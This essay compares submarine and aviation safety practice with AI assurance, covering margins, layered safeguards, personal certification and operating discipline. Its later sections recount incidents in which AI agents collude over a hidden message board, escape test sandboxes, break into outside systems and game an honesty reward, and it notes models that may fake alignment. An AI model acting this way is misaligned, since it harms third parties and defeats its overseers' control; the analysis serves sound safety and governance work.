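Airliners meet targets of around one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, though nobody could test them for that long. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers examine the design thoroughly and develop good reasons to believe it contains few or no faults. Testing then strengthens that belief.

Littlewood and Strigini show that if you know only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, you should expect no better than an even chance that it will run for another 1,000. But if examining the design has made you 95% confident that the program has no faults, Bloomfield and Rushby report that the same clean run supports a prediction about ten times as long. A manufacturer can test for 10,000 hours, put a few aircraft into service for a year, and use that year's record to justify putting more into service.

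AI developers also release models in stages, which is sensible. But they don't get the tenfold gain, because nobody can examine a model's design in that way. Training produces the inner workings, and researchers understand only parts of them. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore think a developer can't justify high confidence that the model itself is free of faults. Their low opinion of what language models can do has dated since they revised their report in June 2025, but greater capability hasn't made models easy to inspect.

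They suggest, using figures they call speculative, that if AI posed a risk to human survival, the acceptable failure rate might be about one in a trillion. For long, complicated tasks, testing could not show that a system met even a target a million times less strict.

### Capability thresholds as a buffer

A frontier safety framework can include a different sort of margin. The developer estimates the capability level at which its current safeguards would no longer be enough, then sets an alarm at a lower level. The gap has to be large enough to cover any progress the model makes before the developer tests it again and improves the safeguards.

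Suppose a dangerous skill doubles every four months and the company tests for it every six. The skill could grow 2.8 times between tests, so the alarm would have to sound at about a third of the dangerous level. If the company then needed four more months to build better safeguards, the skill could double again, so the alarm would have to sound at less than a fifth of the dangerous level.

A company can do this calculation only if it can measure the skill on a consistent scale and knows how fast it is growing. The levels in OpenAI's framework describe what a model can do, so nobody can say that High is, for example, a fifth of Critical. The time between them is easier to measure. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber capability on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model about seven months later, on 1 September. It treated the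 earlier model as High only as a precaution, so the real gap may have been shorter.

Seven months' warning is much better than none, and OpenAI used part of it to prepare stricter limits on access. But a hull's collapse depth doesn't change while the crew checks the depth gauge, whereas a better harness can raise an AI model's capabilities enough to use up the buffer in a day. Tests may also understate those capabilities if testers fail to elicit them fully. A threshold is therefore more like an alarm than a margin, because safety depends on how the developer responds to it.

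### Arguments that a model can't do the harm

If a model lacks the skill to cause a particular disaster, its failure rate hardly matters. An argument based on missing skill can closely resemble a hull calculation. Suppose an attack on a well-defended network takes ten steps, each harder than the last, and the best of a thousand attempts by a model got stuck on the third. The difficulty of the attack is the load, and the margin is the visible distance between the model's limit and the point where the harm begins.

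The distance is hard to interpret, though. A model that stops at step three may be only one skill short of reaching step ten, and the next harness or a little tuning could supply that skill. Experts misjudge these distances too, as AISI did with its Zero Energy network.

Arguments from inability also stop holding as models improve. Dung and Mai give the example of a rule that nobody may build anything more capable than the AI of 2010. Systems within that limit couldn't cause a catastrophe, but the rule would have little chance of success because more capable systems are so valuable. An inability argument is still good evidence for a small model, or for a skill that a frontier model performs very badly, but it is hardest to make for the models that most need a margin.

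### Several safeguards at once

When no single protection is reliable enough, engineers use several. Dung and Mai imagine ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent and disaster requires all ten to fail, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion. If the safeguards always fail in the same circumstances, the chance is one in ten, the same as with a single safeguard.

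Real safeguards fall in between, and even a small shared weakness can cause most of the failures. Suppose a company uses three filters that each miss one attack in 100. If they fail independently, one attack in a million gets through all three. But if the company built them from the same model, and one attack in 1,000 exploits a blind spot they share, then at least one in 1,000 gets through. A fourth filter from the same model, with the same blind spot, wouldn't lower that minimum.

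Submarines can have this problem as well. On the Navy's account, Thresher's leak also cost the crew the propulsion they needed to survive it.

Tests can reveal that safeguards fail together, but proving that they don't is very hard. Butler and Finelli describe two versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the versions should fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they instead fail together once in ten million hours, that is about 1,000 times as often as expected, but testers who ran the pair for a century would probably never see a joint failure.

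Experiments with conventional software give good reason to be cautious. John Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of the same program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so even programmers working separately tend to make mistakes in the same places. Even so, *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, reports clear evidence that different versions together are somewhat more reliable than one.

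To examine how far this problem affects AI, Dung and Mai consider whether each of seven techniques for making models behave well could fail under seven conditions. Three of the cheapest techniques share nearly all their weaknesses. In one, people rate a model's answers; in another, a second model rates them; and in the third, a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one. All three could fail, for example, if the model pretends to share its developers' aims during training, or if checking an answer is no easier than producing it.

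Other combinations of techniques look better. For example, one technique adjusts patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and another has two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Dung and Mai think the debate might expose a deceptive model that the adjustments could miss, and that the adjustments would still work if the two debaters conspired. Both could still fail if a model learned to behave well in training but behaved differently in unfamiliar situations.

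These ratings are the two researchers' judgments, and they call the analysis exploratory. It also covers only ways of training or designing a model, leaving out monitoring and other controls that might fail for different reasons. Even so, it suggests that developers may gain more from adding a mediocre safeguard with different weaknesses than from adding another good one of the same kind.

Bloomfield and Rushby would put the most important safeguards outside the model. A guardrail inside a model relies on the same understanding of the situation as the behaviour it is supposed to check, so one misunderstanding can defeat both. They prefer a separate guard that is as simple as possible and uses a different method. But a guard for a general-purpose model often has to understand language or images, so it needs AI too.

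### Mathematical guarantees

Some researchers want to replace statistical evidence with proof. The best-known proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) by David Dalrymple and colleagues, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system will meet the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee may be a probability, such as a limit on the chance of harm.

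A valid proof covers every case the world model describes, including cases nobody thought to test, so it would solve the problem of the hidden trigger. The physicist Max Tegmark gave a small example in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. His group trained a system to add numbers, used an automated method to turn what it had learned into readable code, and proved that the code would add any numbers correctly. Tegmark wants the law to ban artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety limits, much as it bans the sale of drugs without them.

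Adding numbers is a toy problem, as he says, and it has an exactly defined right answer. Critics doubt that the method will work far beyond such problems. Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, a verifier would need accurate data about the starting conditions, and nobody could collect enough.

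In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that asking for proof that an AI system could not cause biological harm is like asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He likes the idea of using AI to write verified software but doesn't think it can substitute for work on the safety of AI itself. He also thinks developers who built only verified tools would lose to those who built general-purpose systems.

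Supporters reply that AI will make proofs take much less work, and models have become far better at mathematics since 2024. This helps with the verifier more than with the world model, because even a brilliant mathematician can't prove what a new virus will do without knowing the biology.

Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a proof applies to a description of a system and its surroundings, and that the description is never perfect. Other engineers cover the same problem with a margin. A hull designer, for example, calculates strength from an idealised drawing, then adds spare strength because the real hull will differ. A proof about an AI system would need a similar allowance for errors in the world model it relies on, so it can't replace a margin entirely.

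Bloomfield and Rushby call guaranteed safe AI speculative, which seems fair for proofs about a whole frontier model. Proofs about smaller parts are more promising. The software that isolates a model from the internet, for example, has a clear function and operates in a much simpler environment.

### Doesn't SUBSAFE rest on process too?

Someone who wants to copy SUBSAFE could object that this is too much to require of AI. SUBSAFE relies on requirements, records, audits and training, without estimating probabilities. They could argue that if a careful process is enough for submarines, it might also be enough for AI models.

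Aviation offers some support for this. Littlewood and Strigini quote the guidance for certifying airliner software, which sets no numerical target for errors because no available method could show that a program had met one. It recommends good practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini object that good practice falls far short of demonstrating the reliability airliners need, but airliners have an excellent safety record.

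Past success with a process is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Littlewood and Strigini consider a method that has worked on all n products so far. If you start with no other knowledge, the chance that it will work on the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A company that had released ten models without a disaster could therefore claim about a 92% chance of avoiding one with the eleventh. A program that had certified 100 submarines and lost none could claim only about a 99% chance of not losing the next.

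The Navy can be more confident than that because it doesn't rely only on its own record. Its procedures confirm that the shipyard used the right alloy, made the joint properly and tested it under pressure. Engineers then know from physics and long experience what such a joint can withstand. Without those procedures, the calculations of Thresher's designers couldn't help if hundreds of its joints were substandard. SUBSAFE protects a margin that already exists in the design, but even perfect records of a model's training would have no comparable margin to protect.

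Experience with a process also carries over best when the next product closely resembles the last, as submarines usually do. Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are, and this is at least as true of two AI models. In AISI's supply-chain test, GPT-5.5's clean record did not predict Astra's behaviour.

So the reply is only partly right. A SUBSAFE-like process would make an AI company safer by preventing many ordinary mistakes, such as skipping a test, releasing the wrong version or leaving a test environment connected to the internet. But it couldn't establish how far a correctly built model was from failure.

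### Putting the margin outside the model

Nuclear engineers limited how much they relied on software they couldn't fully verify. Littlewood and Strigini report that, under British guidelines from the early 1990s, a safety assessment could never assume that critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. If a plant needed to be safer than that, its designers had to add separate protection.

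An AI regulator could set a similar limit on how much credit a developer may take for a model's good behaviour. Showing that a model fails no more than once in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, which is feasible for many tasks. If the acceptable rate of serious harm were one in a million, other safeguards would have to stop at least 99 of every 100 failures. Those safeguards would have to work even when the model failed, so the developer couldn't count a second copy of the same model as one.

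For some uses, the outside protection can include an engineering margin. Suppose a shop that could survive losing $10,000 in a day lets an AI agent issue refunds. Ordinary payment software, which the agent can't alter, stops all refunds once the day's total reaches $1,000, so the safety factor is ten. The load is an amount of money, everyone knows what failure would look like, and two wrong refunds of the same size cost twice as much as one. The shop doesn't need to know how often the agent makes mistakes or why.

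Limits on an agent's spending, the number of machines it can control, or the amount of a chemical it can order all work this way. They depend on the barrier holding, and OpenAI's agents have already shown that a capable model may look for ways around one. But engineers can inspect and test payment software far more thoroughly than they can a model.

Many of the worst harms have no such quantity to limit. A single answer can give someone a working weapon design, and stolen weights can be copied indefinitely. For these harms, developers still have to rely on thresholds, layers of safeguards and arguments about what the model can do, without knowing how much margin they have left.

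## Who would sign, and what would signing expose them to?

Since nobody can calculate how far a frontier model is from failing, somebody has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In the naval programs, people sign for such decisions. AI developers have no equivalent chain of signatures, and the main laws on frontier AI penalise the company instead of the person who made the decision.

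### Rickover's rule

Rickover (1982) recalled in *Doing a Job* that when he took over the electrical section of the Navy's Bureau of Ships before the Second World War, one man was in charge of design, another of production, a third of maintenance and a fourth of money. Design mistakes showed up in production, and production mistakes showed up in maintenance. He instead gave each man a type of equipment and made him responsible for all four jobs. After that, if anything went wrong, Rickover "knew exactly at whom to point."

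Rickover disliked extra layers of management because they spread responsibility until nobody had it. He also objected to the Defense Department's habit of moving officers every few years. A new officer could blame his predecessor for problems and would leave before the results of his own work appeared.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle* quotes another statement by Rickover, that responsibility can rest only in an individual and that someone who shares or delegates it still has all of it. On this view, two executives who both approve a model's release are each answerable for the whole decision, and a chief executive who leaves the decision to a safety committee is still answerable for it.

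SUBSAFE separates some jobs that Rickover combined, since its program managers control the budget but not the technical requirements. It still follows his rule that every piece of work should have a person's name attached.

### Who signs for a submarine

The chain starts with the worker and ends with a senior official. By Sullivan's account, it looked roughly like this in 2003:

| Who signs or approves | What that person or organisation asserts |
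|---|---|
| Worker | I did this job according to the requirements. |
| Tester or inspector | I carried out this test, and these are the results. |
| Shipyard | Our work complies with the requirements. |
| Navy office that supervises the yard | The yard's work complies. |
| Technical specialist with a warrant | This departure from a requirement carries an acceptable risk. |
| Program manager | The parts of the submarine that SUBSAFE covers are in satisfactory condition for sea trials, or for unrestricted operation. |
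| Certifying official | The technical authority and the safety office agree, and we have discussed and resolved any dissent. |

Most of these claims are narrow, and nobody asserts that the submarine is free of all danger. A welder vouches for one joint and doesn't need to know whether the ballast tanks work. The program manager can't inspect thousands of joints, but can check that someone qualified has signed for the work and that the yard is authorised to do it.

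A false signature can lead to prison. Elaine Thomas was the director of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma that made steel castings for Navy submarines. She falsified strength test results for about thirty years, pleaded guilty to fraud in 2021, and was later sentenced to two and a half years. Prosecutors did not claim that any hull had failed. The threat of prison evidently hadn't deterred her, and the Navy's checks had missed the fraud for decades, so signatures provide little assurance unless someone tests the claims behind them.

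### Who signs for an AI model

Developers normally publish system cards in the company's name. Some of their technical reports list contributors to credit their work, but being listed doesn't mean that a contributor vouches for any particular statement.

Company policies identify some of the decision-makers. An outsider could tell from Anthropic's 2025 policy that the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive were responsible for a release. OpenAI's 2025 framework leaves the final decision to the chief executive or someone he designates. Rickover might have approved of naming who is responsible, but neither policy creates a chain of signatures like the Navy's, in which the people who ran the tests and the people who built the safeguards each sign for their own part.

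Six technology leaders signed the White House accord in September 2026, but they were making promises about how their companies would behave, not certifying that any model had met a requirement.

### What the laws penalise

Three of the main laws on frontier AI put the duties and the fines on the developer:

| Law | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report serious incidents, and make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation |
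| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar to California's | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Assess and reduce serious risks, keep detailed documentation, and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single maximum fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The European fine is much larger, up to €600 million for a company with worldwide sales of €20 billion. A fine that size would get a board's attention, but an executive who had overruled the safety staff would not personally owe any of it.

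None of the three laws appears to require a named officer to certify that a model is fit for release. Individuals can still be held liable under older laws, for instance for defrauding investors or knowingly lying to a federal agency. Those laws punish dishonesty, so they usually wouldn't apply to an executive who carelessly approved a dangerous model but told the truth about it.

### Making the developer pay for harm

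People harmed by a model could also sue the developer. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that American courts might hold a company to a safety standard even if the standard was voluntary. It cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat owner breached the duty of care by operating without a working radio receiver, although doing so was common practice. A receiver was cheap compared with the lost cargo.

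For AI, Kierans and colleagues look to guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, which suggests that developers have a plan to halt a system that poses an unacceptable risk. They thought many developers had no such plan and might already be in breach of their duty of care. Their accusation is out of date for the largest companies, since OpenAI kept its biggest training run on hold in August 2026. The legal argument still applies, because a company that ignores its own plan could be in a worse position than one that never wrote a plan.

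Under the proposal, developers would record every capability they discover during training, including unexpected ones, and write a safety case for each major release. An independent safety board could halt development. A developer that met these standards could get a federal certificate limiting how much it would have to pay after an accident. This limit is based on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the American nuclear industry's liability for radiological damage.

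The cap is the weakest part of the proposal. It limits the compensation without limiting the harm, as Kierans and colleagues acknowledge about nuclear power. Victims or taxpayers would bear any loss above it, and a certified developer would have less reason to do more than the certificate required. Kierans and colleagues also draw a lesson that is tougher on companies from nuclear power, where an operator remains liable for harm that outsiders cause if its own security was inadequate. They think AI developers should similarly answer for misuse of their systems.

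Records would matter in court because fault can be very hard to establish. Kierans and colleagues point out that this is already a problem in hospitals, where a doctor may review an AI system's advice before acting on it. If the patient is harmed, a court may be unable to tell whether the doctor or the software made the mistake. Fault would be even harder to establish when an AI agent works for hours without supervision.

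A developer's lawyers might worry that detailed records would help the people suing it. Kierans and colleagues reply that good records protect a careful company, and cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said this about nuclear power. But AI developers, unlike nuclear operators, haven't had decades to learn what a court will regard as careful.

The proposal also leaves out Rickover's main concern, individual responsibility. It would make the company liable and give a safety board power over the company, but it wouldn't require any individual to sign the safety case.

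### Personal certification in finance

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a publicly traded company to certify each quarterly and annual report. They state that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehoods, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. They must also tell the auditors about serious weaknesses in those controls and any fraud involving managers. An officer who knowingly signs a false certificate can get up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the offence was wilful.

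The requirement that the officer knew the certification was false has proved important. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification under the act, blamed the company's huge accounting fraud on his subordinates. Several of them had pleaded guilty, but a jury acquitted him in 2005.

The chief executive of Google's parent company already has to certify its accounts in this way, and OpenAI's chief executive will have to do the same if OpenAI sells shares to the public. Neither has to sign anything comparable about an AI model.

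Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, depends less on what a manager knew. Regulators approve people before they take the most senior jobs, and each manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in an area the manager is responsible for, regulators can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

One case closely resembles a rushed software release. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure the supplier was ready to run the system, though nobody accused him of lying. Under British rules, a firm can't pay such a fine for its manager, so the amount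 matters more than it would if the company were paying.

New York has a simpler version for cybersecurity. Its Department of Financial Services requires the chief executive and chief information security officer of each regulated firm to sign an annual statement. They must either certify that the firm materially complied with the state's cybersecurity rules or acknowledge that it didn't and identify the failures. The same department is to house the office that oversees frontier developers under the RAISE Act, so it would already have experience with such statements if the state wanted similar ones for AI.

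California came close to requiring a signed statement of compliance. SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have made a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, sign one. The officer would have had to assess how the model might cause severe harm and whether the safeguards might be insufficient, then explain what evidence they had reviewed. An earlier version would have made false statements perjury, but the bill's author removed the criminal penalty after opponents complained. SB 53, which Newsom signed the next year, does not require such a statement.

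### Signing for something nobody understands

Nobody fully understands a frontier model, so an officer who certified one as safe would be guessing, and might come to treat the signature as a formality.

The Navy asks much less of most SUBSAFE signers, since their signatures concern particular work and evidence. Similarly, a financial officer certifies the accounts without checking every invoice.

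Suppose OpenAI had needed signatures before it released GPT-6 Astra. Someone could have signed for AISI's supply-chain result, stating which version was tested and that the classifiers were off. An engineer could have signed that the classifiers were working in the public product and recorded which attacks they had stopped in testing. Both would have been vouching for what they had observed. A senior officer would then have had to sign that, given these results, the release was acceptable.

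That last signature is the difficult one. Its closest Navy equivalent is a specialist's approval of a waiver, which is meant to be an exception. A frontier model has no known margin, so almost every release would depend on a senior officer's judgment.

This makes a named signature more useful, provided the officer is honest about what they don't know. The officer could list the tests the model failed and the questions nobody could answer, then explain why the company should release it anyway. If the model later caused harm, investigators could compare the decision with what the officer knew at the time. This would be much harder with a committee's unsigned "holistic judgment".

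### Would people stop reporting mistakes?

Personal penalties may also make people hide bad news. An engineer who could lose her career over a missed test may not mention it, and her manager may prefer not to ask. This would be especially harmful in AI, because much of what developers know about a model's dangers comes from staff who notice something odd and tell others.

Rickover tried to make sure that bad news reached him. About forty people reported to him directly, and he insisted that ships' captains and his representatives at contractors' sites tell him about problems themselves, in plain English. According to a reader's comment at ChinaTalk, each captain had to write to him regularly, and he sometimes wrote instructions for his staff in the margins of the letters. He also thought managers should take the blame for their subordinates' mistakes, which gives subordinates less reason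 to keep quiet.

This is Rickover's own account of his methods, so it doesn't prove that people told him everything. He had a reputation for being hard to work for, and some of his staff may have been too frightened to be frank. But his approach separates the duty to report a problem from the blame for causing it.

Financial rules do something similar by penalising concealment. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an officer who finds a serious weakness in the company's controls is safer telling the auditors than hiding it. New York's cybersecurity statement lets officers admit that the firm broke the rules. In 2018 British regulators fined the chief executive of Barclays, Jes Staley, £642,430 for trying to find out who wrote an anonymous letter raising concerns about a colleague.

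California has already adopted part of this approach for AI. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, and the largest developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

A law that required signatures could set the penalties according to what the signer did wrong:

- Someone who knowingly signed a false record could face prosecution.
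- A senior officer who approved a release without reading the evidence could face a fine or a ban from similar jobs.
- An officer who disclosed the known problems and made a reasonable decision would face no personal penalty, even if the model later caused harm. The company could still have to compensate the victims.

Junior staff would sign only for their own work, so they wouldn't be blamed for a release they had no power to stop. The few executives who could stop a release would have the heaviest duties, and even after they changed jobs, they would remain answerable for what they had signed. Some candidates for these executive jobs would probably refuse those terms. But executives who had to sign personally might be more willing to wait two weeks for a missing test.

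## Can naval operating discipline be applied to how AI companies run their work?

The executives who sign for a release depend on the people who set up the tests, watch the alarms and control what the computers can reach. A company that cannot prove its model is safe can still do this work carefully. This work went wrong in several of the worst incidents of 2026. At one company, staff investigated an alarm and let the test continue. At another, everyone believed that an internet connection was closed when it was open.

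### How a reactor crew works

The sailors who run a naval reactor did not design it, and many of them are in their early twenties. Strict habits help them stay within limits that engineers worked out beforehand, even when they are tired or new to the job.

Naval operators work from written procedures. If a step doesn't match what an operator sees, she stops, puts the equipment in a safe condition and asks someone senior. She doesn't improvise, but she also doesn't follow the step regardless, which fits Bowman's warning against following procedures blindly.

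When an officer gives a spoken order, the operator repeats it back, carries it out and reports that it is done. Repeating the order takes a few seconds and catches anything misheard. A second person also checks important settings. Before a submarine dives, one sailor sets the valves and switches in a compartment from a list, and an officer then checks them independently.

Sailors don't stand a watch alone until they have qualified for it. A reactor operator spends about six months in a classroom and another six at a training reactor, then has to qualify again aboard ship by demonstrating the job to people who already hold the qualification. The Navy also expects sailors to speak up, a habit known as forceful backup. If a junior operator sees a senior one reach for the wrong switch, he should say so at once.

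Crews drill for fires, leaks and reactor shutdowns while visiting examiners watch. After an error, the crew holds a critique. The people involved write down what they saw and did, agree on a timeline, and only then discuss causes. The written report names who is responsible for each correction. A valve in the wrong position can be enough to start a critique, even if it did no harm.

An AI company could adopt each of these habits:

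| Naval habit | Equivalent in an AI company |
|---|---|
| Follow the procedure or stop | Staff pause a training run or test as soon as the conditions written for it no longer hold |
| Repeat back an order | The company and its contractor each write down which networks a model can reach during a test |
| Check the settings independently | Someone who didn't build the test environment tries to reach the internet from inside it |
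| Qualify before standing watch | Only people who have shown that they can recognise and stop a misbehaving agent go on call |
| Back up a colleague forcefully | Any engineer can pause a run without asking a manager first |
| Drill | Security staff stage an escape without warning the people on call |
| Write a critique after a small error | Staff review a model's first forbidden connection within days, even if it was harmless |

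None of this requires anyone to understand the inside of a model.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The break-in at Hugging Face began during OpenAI's tests of its models' hacking skill. With some safeguards turned off, the company relied on an isolated environment to contain the models. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, used an improvised message board to work together, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

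OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the following sequence:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security alarm led on-call staff to the message board and the hacking test behind it. They advised that the test did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They took it offline and blocked the routes they knew about.
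- On 7 July, the hacking tests resumed. Agents reached the internet again the next day.
- Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's working systems.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely agrees. It says some early signals should have led to a faster response, and that the leaders in charge on 5 July did not know about the message board, although two groups of its staff had already seen it.

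A naval critique after the May sighting would have been the best chance to catch the problem. The team would have had to send the people responsible for containing the agents a written report that the agents were communicating and getting onto the internet. Those people would then have had good reason to look for the same behavior in June and July.

A rule to stop when conditions change might have been enough on 27 June. The on-call staff had to judge whether the activity was dangerous, and the test made this harder because strange network traffic is easy to dismiss when a model is supposed to be hacking something. With a written rule, they would only have had to check whether the agents were still within the test's limits.

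The restart on 7 July was a different kind of mistake. Closing the known security holes was sensible, but it didn't explain why the agents had looked for holes. On a submarine, someone with authority would want to know the cause of a serious fault before putting the equipment back in use.

The test itself was part of the cause. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. According to Wijk and colleagues, the test's creators had estimated that roughly 30–40% of its targets were impossible to attack in the intended way. A procedure requiring staff to confirm that a task could be done would have removed much of the agents' reason to cheat.

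Other naval habits would have helped less. The agents used software flaws that nobody at OpenAI knew about, so no checklist could have included them. Closer watchkeeping would have helped only if someone had acted on the findings. OpenAI already monitored some models' written reasoning, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate depends on hindsight, and when an alarm reached the on-call staff in June, they let the test continue.

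### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The tests ran in environments belonging to Irregular, the security company Anthropic had hired as an outside evaluator. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions told the model it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

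The earliest incident dated from April, so for about three months nobody at either company had noticed, and neither had the two victims Anthropic could reach. The models took credentials from one organisation and got into a database with several hundred rows of real records. In another incident, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real computers.

Naval habits fit this failure better than they fit OpenAI's. If each company had written down what it thought the model could reach, and the other had repeated it back, they would probably have discovered the misunderstanding before the first run. An independent check, such as trying to open an outside web page from inside the test environment, would have been even better because it doesn't rely on anyone's account.

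Forceful backup would have done little here, because a colleague can't object to a mistake nobody has seen. Critiques also depend on someone noticing the mistake. Anthropic's list of what could have helped also includes live monitoring and reading the records more thoroughly afterwards.

Anthropic also could not rely on the models to recognise a real target and stop. One older model identified its target as a real company and continued the attack. Another considered that the internet was probably real, then concluded that it was not. A newer research model stopped when it identified a real target, but it had already broken in. Anthropic rightly warns that three accidents are not a controlled comparison.

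AISI reported a different case on 4 August. One of Anthropic's models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test, but this time the testers had given it internet access on purpose, so checking that the environment was sealed would not have helped. A live watch, kept by someone able to stop the run, could have limited the damage.

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By 31 August, it thought both had contributed. In a later assessment, it acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Better operating habits might have kept these models away from real companies, but they would not have made the models less willing to attack.

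### What the companies changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the post of 31 August, admits that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the setup of the test environment. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments as well. It then asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a common set of practices:

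- By default, the test environment has no internet access, and someone verifies this before every evaluation.
- The evaluator has the model look for ways out of the environment, under close supervision, before the real test begins.
- Someone confirms that the task is possible.
- The instructions say what the model may and may not touch. They tell it not to use the internet, instead of claiming that there is no internet to use.
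- A monitor follows the run and ends it if the model goes outside its limits.

The first is the naval check before a dive, and the second is a drill. The fourth is a small but useful change in communication, because an order, unlike a description, can't be made false by someone misconfiguring the equipment.

OpenAI's most important change is that it now expects the people on call to pause an activity after a severe alarm unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, their uncertainty would have been a reason to stop.

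OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It is developing a way to shut down tests automatically if nobody answers an alarm. OpenAI said in August that many Astra workloads would stay paused until staff had moved them to a stricter security standard.

The company also needs a better record of what it is running. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the models most responsible for the attack had been shut down. Six days later, they found another version still in use. An engineer in charge of a reactor plant would consider it a serious fault in itself not to know which pumps were running.

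OpenAI had another escape within a month of publishing its plans. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, which its staff had not thought necessary in June. The Associated Press reported that the company's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer. Stopping a run promptly limits what an agent can do after it escapes, but it doesn't prevent further escapes.

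### Small errors and the critique

A critique is most useful before anyone has been hurt, and Anthropic provides one good example. In February, staff noticed that a model in training was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer, even when nobody had mentioned one, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Although no harm had occurred yet, the company went back to a version from three days earlier and changed the training tasks. Many managers would have been tempted to keep the three days of work.

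Anthropic later tested what happens when such faults build up. It trained a model on 80 real training tasks in which other models had cheated or could have. The model became willing to break out of a simulated test environment and attack simulated companies. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models. Anthropic doesn't think cheating explains every incident, but the experiment is a good reason to take broken training tasks seriously.

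The reports on Hugging Face are much longer than a critique but explain less about what people did. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and read records that outsiders rarely see. Their agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs, so they could explain in detail why the agents cooperated, but not why people let the test continue. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff responded.

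METR wants future investigations to go further, with independent researchers tracing misbehaviour back to its causes in training and judging whether the developer's remedies would work, The Decoder reports. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR also suggests narrower ones that would establish basic facts sooner. Both would focus mostly on the model. A naval critique would add questions about the staff, such as what the on-call engineer saw on 27 June, what instructions she had and whom she told.

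Anthropic approached its own review in the spirit of a "blameless postmortem", a practice from software companies in which people describe their mistakes without fear of punishment. This is compatible with a critique, which also starts with facts. Blameless reviews can become vague, though, if nobody has to see the corrections through. The Navy addresses this by giving each correction an owner and a date.

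### How quickly can a company learn these habits?

The forum writer who studied high-reliability organisations thinks AI companies need to start years ahead. Their main evidence is the group of five Iowa hospitals that reported no serious safety events after an improvement that took about eight years, by the writer's reading of the group's chart. The group defined these events as cases in which staff departed from the standard of care and a patient suffered more than minor, temporary harm.

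These figures are weak evidence for how long an AI company would need. The hospitals measured themselves, there was no comparison group, and such a count can fall because staff change what they regard as a departure from the standard. Even if the figures are right, eight years is how long one organisation took to reach zero, and most of the benefit may have come sooner. But AI companies might learn more slowly, because hospital staff can see when they have hurt a patient.

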